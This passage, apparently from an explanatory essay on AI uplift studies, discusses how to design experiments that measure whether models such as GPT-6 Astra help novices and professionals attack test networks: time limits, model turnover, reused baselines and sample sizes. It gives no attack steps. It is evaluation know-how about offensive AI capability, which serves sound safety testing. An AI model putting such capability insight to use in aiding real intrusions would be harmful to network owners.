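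Even a 40-hour limit would be too short for some attackers. GPT-6 Astra's median winning run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so the limit would have turned more than half of its successes into failures. The testers could double the limit, but that would double most of the wages. A cheaper solution is to record each attacker's progress at regular intervals, as The Last Ones does with its milestones, and give extra time to a random sample of those still advancing.

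The bigger difficulty is that AI models improve a great deal in a year. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and the newer model was almost three times as fast on Zero Energy. If an experiment used one fixed model, that model would probably be obsolete by the time the experiment ended, as happened in RAND's trial.

The results without AI should stay valid much longer, so the testers could collect them once and reuse them for several models, as long as they kept the networks unchanged. They would first test each new model alone, which would take six weeks at most on the same 25 copies. If the model nearly always succeeded against a network, they could then ask 20 novices to hand the job over to it. If all 20 succeeded, the true success rate for such novices would very likely be above 80%, and the testers wouldn't need the other 30.

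They couldn't save as much on professionals, because a model that fails alone might still succeed when an expert notices that it has misread something and redirects it. Only testing the model with people can show whether human skill still makes a difference on networks it can't beat by itself.
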